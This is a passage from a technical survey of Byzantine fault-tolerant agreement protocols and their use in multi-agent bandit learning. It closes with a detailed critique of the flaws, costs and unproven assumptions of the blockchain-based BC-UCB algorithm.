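Without signatures, three members cannot tolerate even one liar. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant A that an arm's average reward is 0.6, and lieutenant B tells A that the commander said 0.5. If B is lying, the second condition requires A to use 0.6. But the commander may instead be the liar and have told B 0.5. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must use 0.6 in both. By the same reasoning, B must use the 0.5 it received. The two honest lieutenants therefore use different values when the commander is the liar.

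The argument extends to any group of 3f or fewer members with f liars. If a protocol worked for such a group, three members could run it by each simulating at most f of its members. One liar among the three would then control at most f members of the simulated group, so the protocol would also work for three, which is impossible. A committee that uses unsigned messages therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars. It would need ten members to tolerate the three liars in the running example, and a committee of five can tolerate only one liar.

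Reaching agreement with unsigned messages also takes a lot of communication. In Lamport and colleagues' protocol for this case, lieutenants relay what they heard, then what others relayed, and so on for f + 1 rounds, and take majority votes over the results. Agreeing on a single report among 20 agents, three of them liars, takes 99,199 point-to-point messages.

### Signed messages, step by step

Digital signatures make the problem much easier, because a liar can no longer misquote an honest agent. The signed-message protocol of Lamport and colleagues, SM(m), works with any number of members as long as at most m of them lie:

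1. The commander signs its value and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. When a lieutenant receives a correctly signed value that it has not seen before, it adds the value to its set. If fewer than m lieutenants have already signed the message, it adds its own signature and forwards the message to all lieutenants who have not signed.
3. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant applies the same rule to its set. If the set contains exactly one value, the lieutenant uses that value.

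The members can choose what to do with any other set. Suppose they ignore the commander's report if its set is empty or contains several values. Now let a lying commander sign 0.6 for lieutenant A and 0.5 for lieutenant B, and send nothing to lieutenant C. With m = 1, the run takes two rounds:

| Lieutenant | Round 1, from the commander | Round 2, from the others | Final set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
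| A | 0.6 | 0.5 from B | 0.5 and 0.6 | ignore the report |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 from A | 0.5 and 0.6 | ignore the report |
| C | nothing | 0.6 from A, 0.5 from B | 0.5 and 0.6 | ignore the report |

All three agree, and they also know that the commander lied, because only the commander could have signed both values.

Two rounds are too few if C is also a liar. The commander could send 0.6 to A and B and secretly give C a signed 0.5. In round 2, C shows the 0.5 to A but not to B. A then holds two values and ignores the report, while B holds one and uses it. SM(2) adds a third round, in which A forwards the 0.5 to B, so B ignores the report too. C cannot cause the same disagreement by waiting until round 3, because a message in that round needs the signatures of the commander and two lieutenants, and C can supply only its own and the commander's.

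In general, a value that arrives in round f + 1 carries f + 1 signatures. At least one belongs to an honest member, which has already sent the value to everyone else.

Signatures also help on sparse networks, where a Byzantine agent could otherwise rewrite the messages it relays. Lamport and colleagues prove that signed messages allow agreement whenever the honest members form a connected network, although the number of rounds grows with that network's diameter. If the three liars on the ring of 20 sit next to each other, the 17 honest agents form a line and need 19 rounds. If the liars split the honest agents into separate stretches, no protocol can guarantee agreement, because the liars can refuse to pass messages on.

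### Agreement on a false value

A commander can also send the same false value to everyone. If it signs 0.9 for an arm with a mean of 0.5, SM(m) still works correctly and every honest member uses 0.9. The second condition applies only to honest commanders, and even then it guarantees only that the others use the value the commander sent. A validator with a faulty sensor would spread its error in the same way. Lamport and colleagues recommend using several separate sources for any important input, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system.

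The rule for combining reports must therefore limit the effect of false ones. If all 20 agents agree on a list of 20 reports and take the median, three liars who report extreme values shift it by only about a fifth of the standard error of a single report. Signatures let members agree on a list despite any number of liars, but the median is reliable only if most members are honest. In a committee of five with three liars, SM(3) still gives both honest members the same list, but three of its five entries are false, so the liars can set the median to whatever they like.

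### Rounds and messages

No deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer rounds than SM(m). Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, proved that tolerating f faulty members requires f + 1 rounds, even with signatures and even if the faulty members only fail to relay messages. Bandit agents that reached a new agreement after every pull would therefore need four rounds of exchange per pull to tolerate three faulty members.

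Dolev and Strong also reduced the number of messages. Each lieutenant forwards at most two different values, since two are enough to prove that the commander lied. Each report then takes on the order of n² messages for n members, however many values a lying commander signs. With 20 agents, a consistent report takes 361 point-to-point messages and an inconsistent one at most 703. Agreement on all 20 reports takes 7,220 messages if all are consistent, compared with 380 for a plain exchange.

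The quadratic growth is unavoidable for deterministic protocols in which the number of liars can grow in proportion to the group. According to Dolev and Reischuk (1982), in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*, honest members must in the worst case send at least

max{ (n − 1)/2, (1 + f/2)² }

messages. To see where the second term comes from, suppose that an honest commander sends 0, and consider 1 + f/2 members who would not choose 0 if they heard nothing at all. Let them all be liars who act honestly except that they ignore the first f/2 messages they receive and never write to each other. If one of them, p, receives at most f/2 messages, the adversary can make p honest and instead corrupt the members who wrote to it, so that they send it nothing. There are still at most f liars. Now p hears nothing and does not choose 0, while the other honest members see the same messages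 as before and do choose 0. To prevent this, honest members must send more than f/2 messages to each of the 1 + f/2.

For 20 agents and three liars, the formula gives a minimum of only ten messages, so it is mainly useful for showing how the number of messages grows. *Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (2025) shows that the quadratic bound holds even when members receive perfectly accurate predictions in advance.

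*Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (Lewis-Pye, 2026) showed that the quadratic communication comes from delivering the outcome to every honest member. Fixing the outcome takes only on the order of n log n bits, if the protocol may leave a small share ε of the members honest but wrong and the liars make up less than 1/3 − ε of the group. All members then exchange messages a final time, and a majority vote corrects the honest members who were wrong.

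If the learners skip that last exchange, one honest agent could lose 100,000 over the run. With 20 agents and ε = 0.1, at most one honest agent would have the wrong value each time, but the guarantee allows it to always be the same one.

Signatures make messages longer, because a proof that a majority of members support a value normally contains a separate signature from each. Threshold signatures compress them into one, but the members' keys must be related. Dufay and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI*, point out that this requires either a trusted dealer during setup, which is awkward for a system meant to avoid trusted parties, or another complicated protocol. Their protocol uses ordinary signatures, although someone must still give every member the others' public keys, and it tolerates any minority of dishonest members. It needs on the order of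 n^2.3 bits for n members, where earlier protocols of this kind needed n³. The gain is modest for small committees, because the new bound depends more heavily on signature length. With 256-bit signatures and 57 members, the reduction is about a factor of three, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### PBFT and HotStuff

SM(m) assumes that every message arrives within a known time. If an honest member's message is late, the others may finish without it and disagree. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents PBFT, a protocol whose honest members never disagree, however long messages take. PBFT needs delays to stay within reasonable limits only so that it can make progress.

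A committee of n members can tolerate f liars only if n is at least 3f + 1, even when members sign their messages. Members must be able to continue after hearing from all but f of the others, since the liars may stay silent. But the silent members may be honest and slow, in which case f of those who replied may be liars. The n − 2f honest replies must still outnumber the f false ones, so n must exceed 3f.

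Under PBFT, one member, the primary, proposes a value. The others tell everyone that they have received the proposal. Once a member has enough matching announcements, it tells everyone that it is ready to commit, and it acts on the value after receiving 2f + 1 such messages, where f is the number of liars. With ten members and three liars, it needs seven messages. Any two groups of seven out of ten share at least four members, at least one of whom is honest, and an honest member never supports two conflicting proposals. The primary can therefore delay a decision, but it cannot make honest members accept different values. The second round of announcements ensures that an accepted value survives if the members replace the primary.

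In *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018), validators send their votes to the leader. The leader uses a threshold signature to combine them into a certificate, which it sends back to all the validators.

| | PBFT | HotStuff |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the votes | every member | the leader |
| Signatures sent per decision, honest leader | order n² | order n |
| Signatures sent to replace a leader | order n³ | order n |
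| Messages per decision with ten members | 180 | 72 |

Replacing a leader in PBFT takes a lot of communication because the new leader must pass on evidence from most of the members about what they had accepted. HotStuff adds another voting phase, after which a new leader can continue from the most recent certificate it has. This makes each decision slightly slower but lets the committee change leaders often. In tests with more than 100 members, Yin and colleagues found that HotStuff's speed was comparable to that of BFT-SMaRt, an established system based on PBFT.

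A HotStuff leader is a hub, but it has much less power than the lying hubs described earlier because it cannot forge the other members' votes. It can still propose a false estimate. To detect this, the members would need to see the signed reports behind the proposal and repeat the calculation. They would also have to accept that some reports are missing. If three of ten members sent false reports, a leader could leave out three honest reports, but the median of the remaining seven would still lie within the range of the honest reports.

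Like SM(m), PBFT cannot guarantee that what the honest members agree on is true. Castro and Liskov note that a dishonest user with permission to write to a shared file can fill it with garbage, and all honest members will store the same garbage.

### Drawing the committee by lot

A small committee can reach agreement on behalf of all the agents with far fewer messages. Suppose seven of the 20 agents serve as validators. Every agent signs its report and sends it to the validators, who use SM(3) to agree on the list of reports and then send the result to the other 13 agents. Each of these accepts the value that at least four validators report. Because only three of the 20 agents are liars, at least four of the seven validators are always honest. This takes 980 messages instead of 7,220.

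A small committee drawn from a large group with many liars isn't guaranteed to have enough honest members, and a permanent committee gives attackers an obvious target. *Algorand* (2016) therefore proposes a blockchain that draws new committees by lot. It calls the method cryptographic sortition, after the practice of selecting officials at random.

The draw uses a verifiable random function. An agent combines its secret key with a public seed and the name of the role to be filled, and the function returns a number and a proof. The number looks random to everyone else, but the key and the inputs determine it, so the agent cannot try again for a better one. If the number falls below a threshold, the agent gets a seat on the committee, and anyone can check the proof with the agent's public key. *Dandelion* (2021) explains that Algorand derives the seed from the latest published block and weights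 the draw by account balance, so that nobody gains seats by splitting one account into many.

Nobody else knows who is on the committee until its members send their messages. By then it is too late to bribe or attack them, because a different committee carries out each step, as *Formal Modeling and Verification of the Algorand Consensus Protocol in CADP* (2025) describes. This protection depends on Algorand's assumption, noted by the research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019), that an adversary may corrupt a member after it has sent a message but cannot withdraw messages already on their way. If the adversary can withdraw them, even randomised protocols need on the order of f² communication.

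Private draws also make the committee's size uncertain. If each of the 20 agents has a one-in-four chance of a seat, the committee has five members on average, but about one draw in 315 selects nobody. Liars outnumber honest members in about 1.3% of draws, compared with 0.9% for a committee of exactly five.

### How large a committee must be

The figure of 0.9% comes from counting committees. There are 15,504 ways to choose five validators from 20 agents. A Byzantine majority requires all three Byzantine agents, and the other two seats can go to any two of the 17 honest agents, which gives 136 committees. The probability is 136/15,504, or 0.88%. If the agents draw a new committee in every round, a million rounds will produce nearly 8,800 committees with a Byzantine majority on average.

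If a bad committee can only make the agents pull a wrong arm in its own round, such committees add about 880 to each honest agent's regret on average, more than the 605 guaranteed under a trusted server. A permanent committee of five would add the same amount on average, because it has a 0.88% chance of being bad for all million rounds. Redrawing is much more dangerous if one bad committee can do lasting damage, for example by writing false totals into a permanent record, because the first bad committee would appear after about 114 rounds on average.

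With any fixed risk per draw, the number of bad rounds is proportional to the length of the run, and so is the regret they add. The committee must therefore grow with T. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random sample's average is likely to stray from the true one, gives a sufficient size. Let β be the Byzantine share of a large population and c the number of validators. Liars fill at least half the seats only if their share exceeds its expected value by 1/2 − β, and the probability of this is at most

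exp(−2c(1/2 − β)²).

This is no more than 1/T if

c ≥ ln T / (2(1/2 − β)²).

For β = 0.15 and a million rounds, the formula gives 13.8/0.245, or 57 members after rounding up. The expected number of bad committees in the whole run is then at most one. Each tenfold increase in T adds between nine and ten members. To limit the chance of even one bad committee to 1%, the formula gives 76 members. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the size needed, and an exact calculation for the first case gives 35 members instead of 57.

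Protocols such as PBFT need more than two thirds of the committee to be honest, so 1/3 replaces 1/2 in the formula. This makes a great difference when liars are common:

| Byzantine share of the population | Members for an honest majority | Members for more than two thirds honest |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 57 | 206 |
| 25% | 111 | 995 |
| 30% | 173 | 6,217 |

The required size in the last column grows without limit as the Byzantine share approaches one third, so such a committee eventually has to include almost everyone, as Hu, Yao and Li (2026) note in *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience*. They repeatedly draw committees with a simple honest majority, but their protocol needs a trusted dealer to supply the first seed. *QScale* (2025) also found that, in systems of 500 and 1,000 members, a fixed committee had to be nearly as large as the whole system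 to make conflicting decisions rare enough.

Larger committees also need more rounds. One with 57 members may contain 28 liars, so SM(28) would take 29 rounds for every agreement. Dufay and Wattenhofer note that the lower bounds on rounds and messages apply only to deterministic protocols, and that randomised ones can need fewer of both.

A committee with an honest majority can still fail to reach agreement if some honest votes are left out. Ethereum, a blockchain, uses committees of at least 128 validators, which makes a two-thirds Byzantine majority extremely unlikely. But according to *Wonderboom* (2026), only about 16 randomly selected representatives pass on each committee's votes. If a third of all validators are Byzantine, there is about a 1 in 69,000 chance that a committee has no honest representative, in which case its representatives could leave out honest votes.

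### Do learners need exact agreement?

A bandit agent can usually tolerate a small difference between its estimate and everyone else's. If two agents put the best arm at 0.601 and 0.599 and the other arms at about 0.5, both pull the same arm. *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Dolev, Lynch and colleagues, 1986) studies a goal that fits this case and is weaker than exact agreement. Each honest member must finish with a value that is within a chosen distance ε of every other honest member's value and inside the range of the honest members' starting values.

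In each round of the protocol, every member sends its current value to all the others, then discards the f highest and f lowest values it holds, where f is the maximum number of dishonest members. It sorts the rest, takes the lowest and every f-th one after it, and averages these to get its next value. Dishonest members can send different values to different honest members, but any two honest members' lists differ in at most f places, and taking only every f-th value limits how far apart this can push their averages. If there are at least 3f + 1 members, the spread of honest values at least halves in each round.

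With 20 agents and three liars, each round shrinks the spread of honest estimates fivefold. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so three rounds always bring these estimates to within 0.008 of each other. This takes 1,140 messages, while exact agreement takes 7,220 through SM(3) but only 980 through seven validators. Approximate agreement is faster than exact agreement, which takes four rounds, unless the estimates must be very close. Reaching a spread of 0.0001 takes six rounds.

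Approximate agreement has a clearer advantage when nobody knows how long messages may take. No deterministic protocol that is certain to finish can then guarantee exact agreement if even one member may be faulty. Dolev and colleagues show that approximate agreement is still possible with at least 5f + 1 members, which is 16 for three liars. In the example, the spread halves each round, so reaching 0.01 takes seven rounds after an initial exchange.

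Neither form of agreement guarantees a better estimate than an agent could obtain alone. The honest range is wide when the agents have little data. For 17 honest averages based on equal numbers of pulls, it typically spans about 3.6 standard errors, and each honest agent's own average lies inside it. The benefit of pooling comes from the averaging or the median, and an agent can get most of that benefit without reaching agreement with the others. The trimmed-mean algorithm in effect performs only one round of filtering, and its regret guarantee doesn't require any two agents to hold the same estimate.

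Agreement matters more when learners build on one another's results. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) studies participants who jointly train a model by exchanging gradients, the directions in which to adjust it. Liars can prevent honest participants from receiving the same set of gradients, so the honest participants' models may drift apart unless each aggregation step includes approximate agreement. The paper shows that existing methods lose their guarantees when participants combine gradients with the geometric median, a many-dimensional version of the median, and gives an algorithm that restores those guarantees. UCB agents need this protection less because each can keep learning from its own rewards.

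Agents with close estimates can still make different decisions. Suppose a group drops any arm whose estimated gap exceeds 0.05. If one agent estimates the gap at 0.0499 and another at 0.0501, only the second drops the arm, and their lists of remaining arms no longer match. Reducing ε makes this rarer but cannot rule it out. Agents that need identical lists must therefore agree exactly on the estimate or vote on the decision itself. The same is true of agents that keep a common record or pay one another according to the result, as in the blockchain protocol BC-UCB, whose validators use signed messages to agree on what to record.

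## Bandit learning through validators on a blockchain: the BC-UCB algorithm

BC-UCB, which Xu and Klabjan introduced in 2024, has validators combine the agents' reports. In every round, the validators filter the reports, agree on one estimate per arm and record it on a blockchain, a shared list of records kept on many computers, none of which can alter it unnoticed. Agents receive their rewards only if a program on the blockchain approves the record. Xu and Klabjan state that honest agents' regret grows only as log T, even in some cases where most agents are malicious. But their proofs have serious gaps, and parts of the design need someone who already knows which agents are malicious.

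Malicious agents may attack the coordination itself, for example by sending different lists to different validators. The design addresses this threat, which other bandit protocols mostly ignore. If the protocol works, all honest agents use the same estimate, no single agent can choose it, and the blockchain keeps a permanent record that anyone can check. Xu and Klabjan point out that earlier work on learning with blockchains relied mainly on experiments and lacked regret bounds.

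The first author's publication list (Xu, 2026) includes BC-UCB only as a 2024 workshop paper, which received an honourable mention. In *Open Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit with Applications in Permissionless Blockchain*, Xu and Klabjan (2026) have since studied groups that agents can join or leave at any time.

### One round, from arm choice to payment

A run begins with a burn-in of L rounds, where L grows as log T. Honest agents pull the arms in rotation during this period, so each finishes with about L/K pulls of every arm. Each later round has eight steps:

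1. Each honest agent pulls the arm with the highest global estimate plus a bonus of √(C₁ ln t / n), where n is the agent's own number of pulls of that arm and C₁ is a constant. It does not yet receive the reward.
2. A verifiable random function selects the validators, and the commanders who will propose results to them. Each agent's chance depends on its trust coefficients, which start at 1, so at first every agent is both a validator and a commander.
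3. Each agent sends the validators its own average reward from every arm, but not its pull counts.
4. Each validator filters the reports as in the trimmed-mean algorithm, with f equal to the number of malicious agents.
5. Each commander signs its list of remaining reports and sends it to the other validators through SM(m), the signed-message protocol. The validators accept a list if it matches what more than half of them hold.
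6. The validators average the reports on the accepted list, then take the midpoint between this average and the last approved estimate.
7. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, approves the new block of records if the estimate is at most 2.
8. If the contract approves the block, the environment pays the agents and sends them the new estimates. Otherwise, nobody receives anything.

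If the reports that survive trimming average 0.596 for the best arm and the last approved estimate was 0.600, the new estimate is their mean, 0.598. Reusing the old estimate does not cause the lasting error that made running consensus with trimming fail, because agents report only averages of their own rewards. If a lie affects one block, its influence halves in each later round.

The smart contract's check is very weak. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so any average of plausible reports is below 2. The contract in effect checks only that the validators have agreed on something, so it would approve an estimate of 0.9 for an arm with a mean of 0.5.

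The payment also depends on whose reports the validators used. If the accepted list contains only honest reports, every agent receives its full reward. If it contains a malicious report, each honest agent receives its reward minus c, and each malicious agent receives its reward plus c. Xu and Klabjan intend the deduction to make honest agents filter carefully and the extra payment to give malicious agents a reason to take part.

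When agreement fails, the contract rejects the block and withholds rewards. An honest agent that pulled the best arm then loses 0.6 on average, compared with 0.1 for pulling an inferior arm. If one block in six failed, the agent would lose as much as if it had pulled an inferior arm in every round.

### One liar can stop every payment

SM(m) guarantees that all honest validators receive the same list from each commander, but not that they had the same list beforehand. In step 3, a Byzantine agent can send each validator a slightly different average, close enough to the honest agents' averages to survive trimming. The honest validators then have different lists, so each honest commander proposes a list that no other validator holds. Because no list matches a majority, the contract rejects the block.

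A single liar could do this in every round. Honest agents would then never receive a reward and would each lose 600,000 over the run, six times as much as they could lose if a lying server steered them to an inferior arm. Xu and Klabjan's proofs do not cover this attack, because their notation gives each malicious agent one report per arm per round, as if all validators received the same number.

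The flaw is easy to repair. Each agent can act as commander for its own report, as in the committee protocols already described, and the validators can filter the reports after agreeing on them. With 20 agents, the repaired version still requires 20 runs of the signed-message protocol.

### What secure computation hides

The check on pull counts in step 4 uses secure multi-party computation, cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to one another. As in the consistency filter, a validator with n pulls of an arm ignores any agent with n/k pulls or fewer, where k is a threshold. Here each agent enters its counts privately, and the validator learns only whether the agent passes for every arm.

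Malicious validators can usually work out an honest agent's actions and rewards from the averages it reports, although Xu and Klabjan argue that hiding the counts prevents this. An honest agent pulls one arm per round, so at most one of its averages changes. A validator that sees the agent's reports in consecutive rounds can usually identify the arm, keep a count of the pulls and calculate each reward. At the start of the run every agent is a validator, including the malicious ones.

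Real protection would require hiding the averages too. In *SAMBA*, Ciucanu, Lafourcade and colleagues (2022) designed a protocol with stronger privacy aims for a different setting, where a central server coordinates several data owners. Each owner holds the data for one arm, and the algorithm selects which owner to query in each round. Ciucanu and colleagues report that the protocol earns the same total reward as the unprotected version and that its cryptographic overhead grows in proportion to input size. However, Marcadet (2024), one of SAMBA's designers, reports that the protocol is insecure and presents a repaired version called Tango.

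Another option is secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing individually. An agent with 12 pulls could send the pieces 5, −20 and 27 to three separate nodes. If every agent does this, each node can add up the pieces it receives, and the three sums add up to the group's total. *Secure Protocols for Best Arm Identification Using Secret Sharing* does this with several aggregation nodes and one node that compares results, so that no node has access to the complete reward data. Secret sharing could hide BC-UCB's averages as well as its counts, but trimming would be harder because the validators would have to sort hidden numbers.

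### The seven theorems

Xu and Klabjan state seven theorems, all with regret of order log T. In each, they assume that at least one validator is honest, that malicious agents can forge signatures only with a tiny probability, and that the secure computation works. In some, they distinguish between report attackers, who only send false averages, and agreement attackers, who disrupt the exchange among validators.

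| Theorem | Honest share required | Charge | Extra assumptions or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two thirds | fixed | none |
| 2 | half | depends on the error | a revised filter and a wider bonus |
| 3 | a quarter | depends on the error | limits on each type of attacker; validators block agents that sign conflicting lists |
| 4 | any | depends on the error | fewer than N/2 − 1 attackers of each type; agreement attackers send honest reports |
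| 5 | any | depends on the error | as in 4, with different chances of becoming commander for honest and malicious agents |
| 6 | any | fixed | as in 4, and false reports always differ noticeably from honest ones |
| 7 | any | fixed | as in 6, with validators chosen by reputation |

The blocklist in Theorem 3 is a good use of signatures, because validators can ignore all later reports from a commander caught signing conflicting ones. But signatures don't expose an agent that sends everyone the same false average.

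The low honest shares in the table are partly misleading. Theorem 3 requires fewer than H − 1 report attackers, where H is the number of honest agents, and fewer than N/2 − 1 agreement attackers. With N = 20 agents, these limits can hold only if at least seven are honest, which is more than a quarter of the group.

Theorem 4 allows at most eight attackers of each type in a group of 20, so "any" means at least four honest agents. Agreement attackers must still send truthful averages, and report attackers must follow the agreement protocol, so at least 12 of the 20 agents behave honestly at each stage. The theorem does not cover 16 Byzantine agents that can each attack both stages.

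The theorems assume a forgery probability of about l^(1−T), where l is the signature length in bits and T is the number of rounds. This is impossibly small for signatures of ordinary length. For 256-bit signatures and a million rounds, it is about 2^(−8,000,000), but an attacker who guesses a signature succeeds with probability 2^(−256). A signature would need about 25 million bits to make guessing as unlikely as the theorems assume. The error has no practical importance, because 2^(−256) is already negligible.

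### Logarithmic regret without a gain from cooperation

The main part of Theorem 1's bound on group regret is

H · Σ (4C₁ ln T / Δ + π²Δ/3),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The bound grows as log T, but each of the H honest agents contributes a full term, as it would if it learned alone. Nothing in the formula becomes smaller when more agents share their data.

This makes the guarantee weaker than the one Zhu and colleagues proved for the trimmed-mean algorithm, whose regret bound is never worse than UCB1's. Xu and Klabjan say that an agent with too few honest neighbours has higher regret under the earlier algorithm than it would have alone, but this contradicts that guarantee.

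Theorem 1 also requires C₁ to be at least 6Hkσ², where σ² measures the noise in the rewards and k is the threshold for pull counts. The proof takes k to be between 1 and 2. Elsewhere, the paper requires k to be at least the largest number of times any agent has pulled the arm, divided by L/K, the number of pulls from the burn-in.

These two conditions soon conflict. By round t, every agent has pulled some arm at least t/K times, so k must be at least t/L for that arm. With a burn-in of 1,000 rounds, k reaches 2 by round 2,000 and at least 1,000 by the end of the run. Since L grows only as log T, no fixed C₁ is large enough for runs of every length. If C₁ grows as the theorem requires, the regret bound grows in proportion to T.

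A simpler argument avoids the problem. All honest agents pull the same arms during the burn-in, and afterwards they use the same estimates and the same rule. As long as the contract approves every block and the honest agents break ties in the same way, they pull the same arm in every round. Their pull counts are then identical, so every honest agent passes the check for any fixed k above 1.

Even with this repair, the constant is too large for the bound to be informative in the running example. Rewards of 0 or 1 have a σ² of about 0.25, so 17 honest agents need a C₁ of at least 25.5. This makes the bound about 127,000 per agent, but no agent can lose more than 100,000 by pulling inferior arms. The bound remains almost 13 times the UCB1 bound however long the run lasts.

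Adding honest agents raises each agent's bound, because C₁ is proportional to H. Ten times as many would make the bound about ten times as high. The factor H comes from an inequality that allows for the worst possible correlation between the agents' averages. The proof also allows one report to carry all the weight in the estimate, although the algorithm gives equal weight to the reports that survive trimming. A more careful proof could probably show a gain from cooperation, but the agents would also need a smaller C₁ in their bonus to benefit from it.

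### When a truthful report is the worst attack

Theorem 1 assumes that honest agents pay no charges after the burn-in. To justify this, the proof cites a lemma by Zhu and colleagues as if it showed that trimming removes every malicious report. The lemma shows only that any malicious report that survives trimming falls between two honest ones. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the resulting estimate can be biased, but the proof assumes it is unbiased.

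The validators usually keep a malicious agent's report if it is accurate. Suppose the three malicious agents in the example behave like honest ones. For a given arm, the chance that all three are among the six discarded reports is 680/38,760, or 1.8%. In the other 98% of cases, the validators use at least one malicious agent's report, so honest agents incur the charge in nearly every round.

With c = 0.1, each honest agent would lose about 100,000 over the run, as much as if it had always pulled an inferior arm. The paper draws c at random between 0 and 1. If c were 0.5, each honest agent would lose about 500,000 and each malicious agent would gain the same amount. The entire loss comes from the charge, because the accurate reports do not harm the estimates.

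Xu and Klabjan recognise this problem later in the paper. They note that malicious agents do best by sending accurate information, and that a fixed charge makes regret grow in proportion to T if malicious reports are close to honest ones. Theorem 1 does not rule out such reports, so its bound cannot be correct as stated.

Theorem 6 excludes them by assuming that every report attacker's averages differ from honest ones by a minimum amount related to a number ε, which the validators know in advance. The validators first calculate a trimmed average, then keep only the reports within ε/2 of it. This removes the remaining liars if the assumption holds and honest averages are already precise enough. But a Byzantine agent can always tell a smaller lie, or tell the truth and collect the charge. The formal assumption also contradicts the proof, because it places all report attackers outside a certain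 set, while the proof assumes that they meet the set's definition.

### A charge that almost disappears

Theorems 2 to 5 replace the fixed charge with one that depends on the error in the global estimates. For each arm, the environment raises the difference between the estimate and the true mean to the sixth power. The charge is the smallest of these values.

An error of 0.1 on every arm therefore results in a charge of only one millionth of a unit per round for each honest agent. If the estimate for even one arm is exact, the charge is zero, however wrong the others are. This largely solves the problem of accurate malicious reports, but it also leaves little reason to filter carefully. The environment needs every arm's true mean to calculate the charge, and anyone who knew these means could tell the agents which arm is best.

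The agents also explore much more under this scheme. Their bonus becomes

(C₁ ln t / n)^(1/6),

which shrinks very slowly as n grows. To reduce an ordinary UCB bonus by half, an agent needs four times as many pulls, but here it needs 64 times as many. The bonus falls to half the gap only after 64C₁ ln T / Δ⁶ pulls. The paper has 4 in place of 64, apparently because it keeps the factor from the ordinary bonus.

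At a gap of 0.1, 1/Δ⁶ is a million. Even without the factor of 64, and with C₁ = 1, each inferior arm would need 13.8 million pulls, nearly 14 times the length of the run. With the correct factor of 64, the figure is 884 million. Theorem 2's bound is logarithmic in T, but it gives no useful limit unless the run is extremely long.

The actual loss would be smaller than this bound suggests. A UCB agent keeps the sum of estimate and bonus nearly equal across all the arms, so it is possible to estimate how it would divide a million pulls. If we ignore random errors in the estimates, false reports and charges, the results are:

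| Bonus | Pulls of each inferior arm | Regret per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 2,500 | 2,200 |
| BC-UCB, Theorem 1, with C₁ = 25.5 | 24,000 | 21,600 |
| BC-UCB, Theorem 2, with C₁ = 1 | 38,700 | 34,800 |

Both versions of BC-UCB do better than choosing arms at random, which would lose 90,000, but they lose about 10 and 16 times as much as UCB1. A smaller bonus might work well in practice, since pooled estimates are more accurate than an agent's own. Xu and Klabjan report no experiments that could test this.

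### Who knows which agents are malicious?

In bandit theory, the environment is whatever produces the rewards. BC-UCB's environment must also check whether the accepted list contains a malicious report, charge the honest agents and pay the malicious ones. This requires knowing which agents are malicious. A party with that knowledge could publish the names, and the honest agents could then pool their reports without a filter.

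Theorem 5 requires the same knowledge for selecting commanders. An honest agent becomes a commander in each round with probability 1 − ln T/T, which is 0.999986 in the example. A malicious agent's probability is ln(f/η)/L, where η is the permitted chance that some malicious agent never becomes a commander during the burn-in. With η = 0.01 and L = 1,000, this is 0.0057.

The low probability is meant to give every malicious agent at least one turn as commander during the burn-in, so that validators can catch it signing conflicting lists. But an agent that behaves honestly during its turn escapes detection. The saving is also small, with an average of about 17 commanders per round instead of 20.

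In Theorem 7, the system selects validators by reputation, but it still has to know roughly how many agents are honest. A smart contract scores each agent by how closely its report matches the global estimate and subtracts a penalty if the agent alters the result during the agreement stage. The agents with the highest scores become validators. Their number must be between H and 2H − 1, where H is the number of honest agents. If all honest agents rank above all malicious ones, a committee of this size includes every honest agent, and they form a majority.

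With 17 honest agents out of 20, however, the committee must have at least 17 members. This minimum seems unnecessary, because a smaller committee chosen from the top of such a ranking would be entirely honest.

A malicious agent can get a high score by copying the last published global estimate. This estimate changes little between rounds, so the copied report may match the new one better than honest averages do, which contain random errors. The agent could then become a validator and attack the agreement. Its penalty would depend on how much it altered the result, so a small change would bring almost no penalty. The proof assumes a much larger minimum penalty, which neither of the two printed versions of the formula provides. The score depends only on the current round, so an agent's earlier attacks would not lower its score.

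Xu and Klabjan say that agents cannot manipulate their scores because the smart contract keeps the scoring rule secret. On a public blockchain, however, participants can normally read a contract's code.

The random draws are also insecure. The paper makes each agent's random seed public in advance and generates the agent's secret key from it, so anyone could calculate all the keys and predict every future committee. If agents use the same keys to sign messages, an attacker could also forge their signatures. Keeping the seeds private would solve this, but someone would still have to establish which public key belongs to which agent, and that each agent has only one.

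### Messages and delay

The paper does not count messages. If all 20 agents are validators and commanders in every round, as they are at the start, then by the earlier counts, sending the averages takes 380 point-to-point messages and agreeing on all 20 commanders' lists takes 7,220. The total is 7,600 per round and 7.6 billion over the run, even if nobody sends conflicting lists. Secure computation and the blockchain's own traffic would add more.

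That is 20 times as many messages as DDUCB sends on the complete network, and most are much longer. A list contains up to 140 numbers (14 reports for each of 10 arms), so the run transmits about a trillion numbers. With the eight commanders that Theorem 1 requires for a group of 20, the total would fall to 3.3 billion messages.

Agents also have to wait for the new estimates before they choose their next arm. The pseudocode runs SM(20) for one commander after another, and each run allows for 21 rounds of messages, so each pull takes 420 rounds. If a round takes a tenth of a second, each pull takes 42 seconds and a million pulls take 16 months. If all the commanders worked at once and the validators allowed for only three liars, agreement would take four rounds per pull, and the million pulls would take less than five days.

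Agreeing less often would save far more. If the validators agreed only at the end of epochs that doubled in length, a million rounds would need 20 agreements and about 152,000 messages. But BC-UCB withholds rewards until the contract approves a block, so agents would wait nearly half the run for the rewards from the last epoch. They couldn't learn from their own pulls during that time, and if the final agreement failed, they would lose all those rewards.

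## When anyone can join or leave

All the protocols so far start with a fixed list of agents. BC-UCB, for example, runs on a permissioned blockchain, where someone decides who may take part. In an open group, agents may arrive or leave in any round, which causes several problems.

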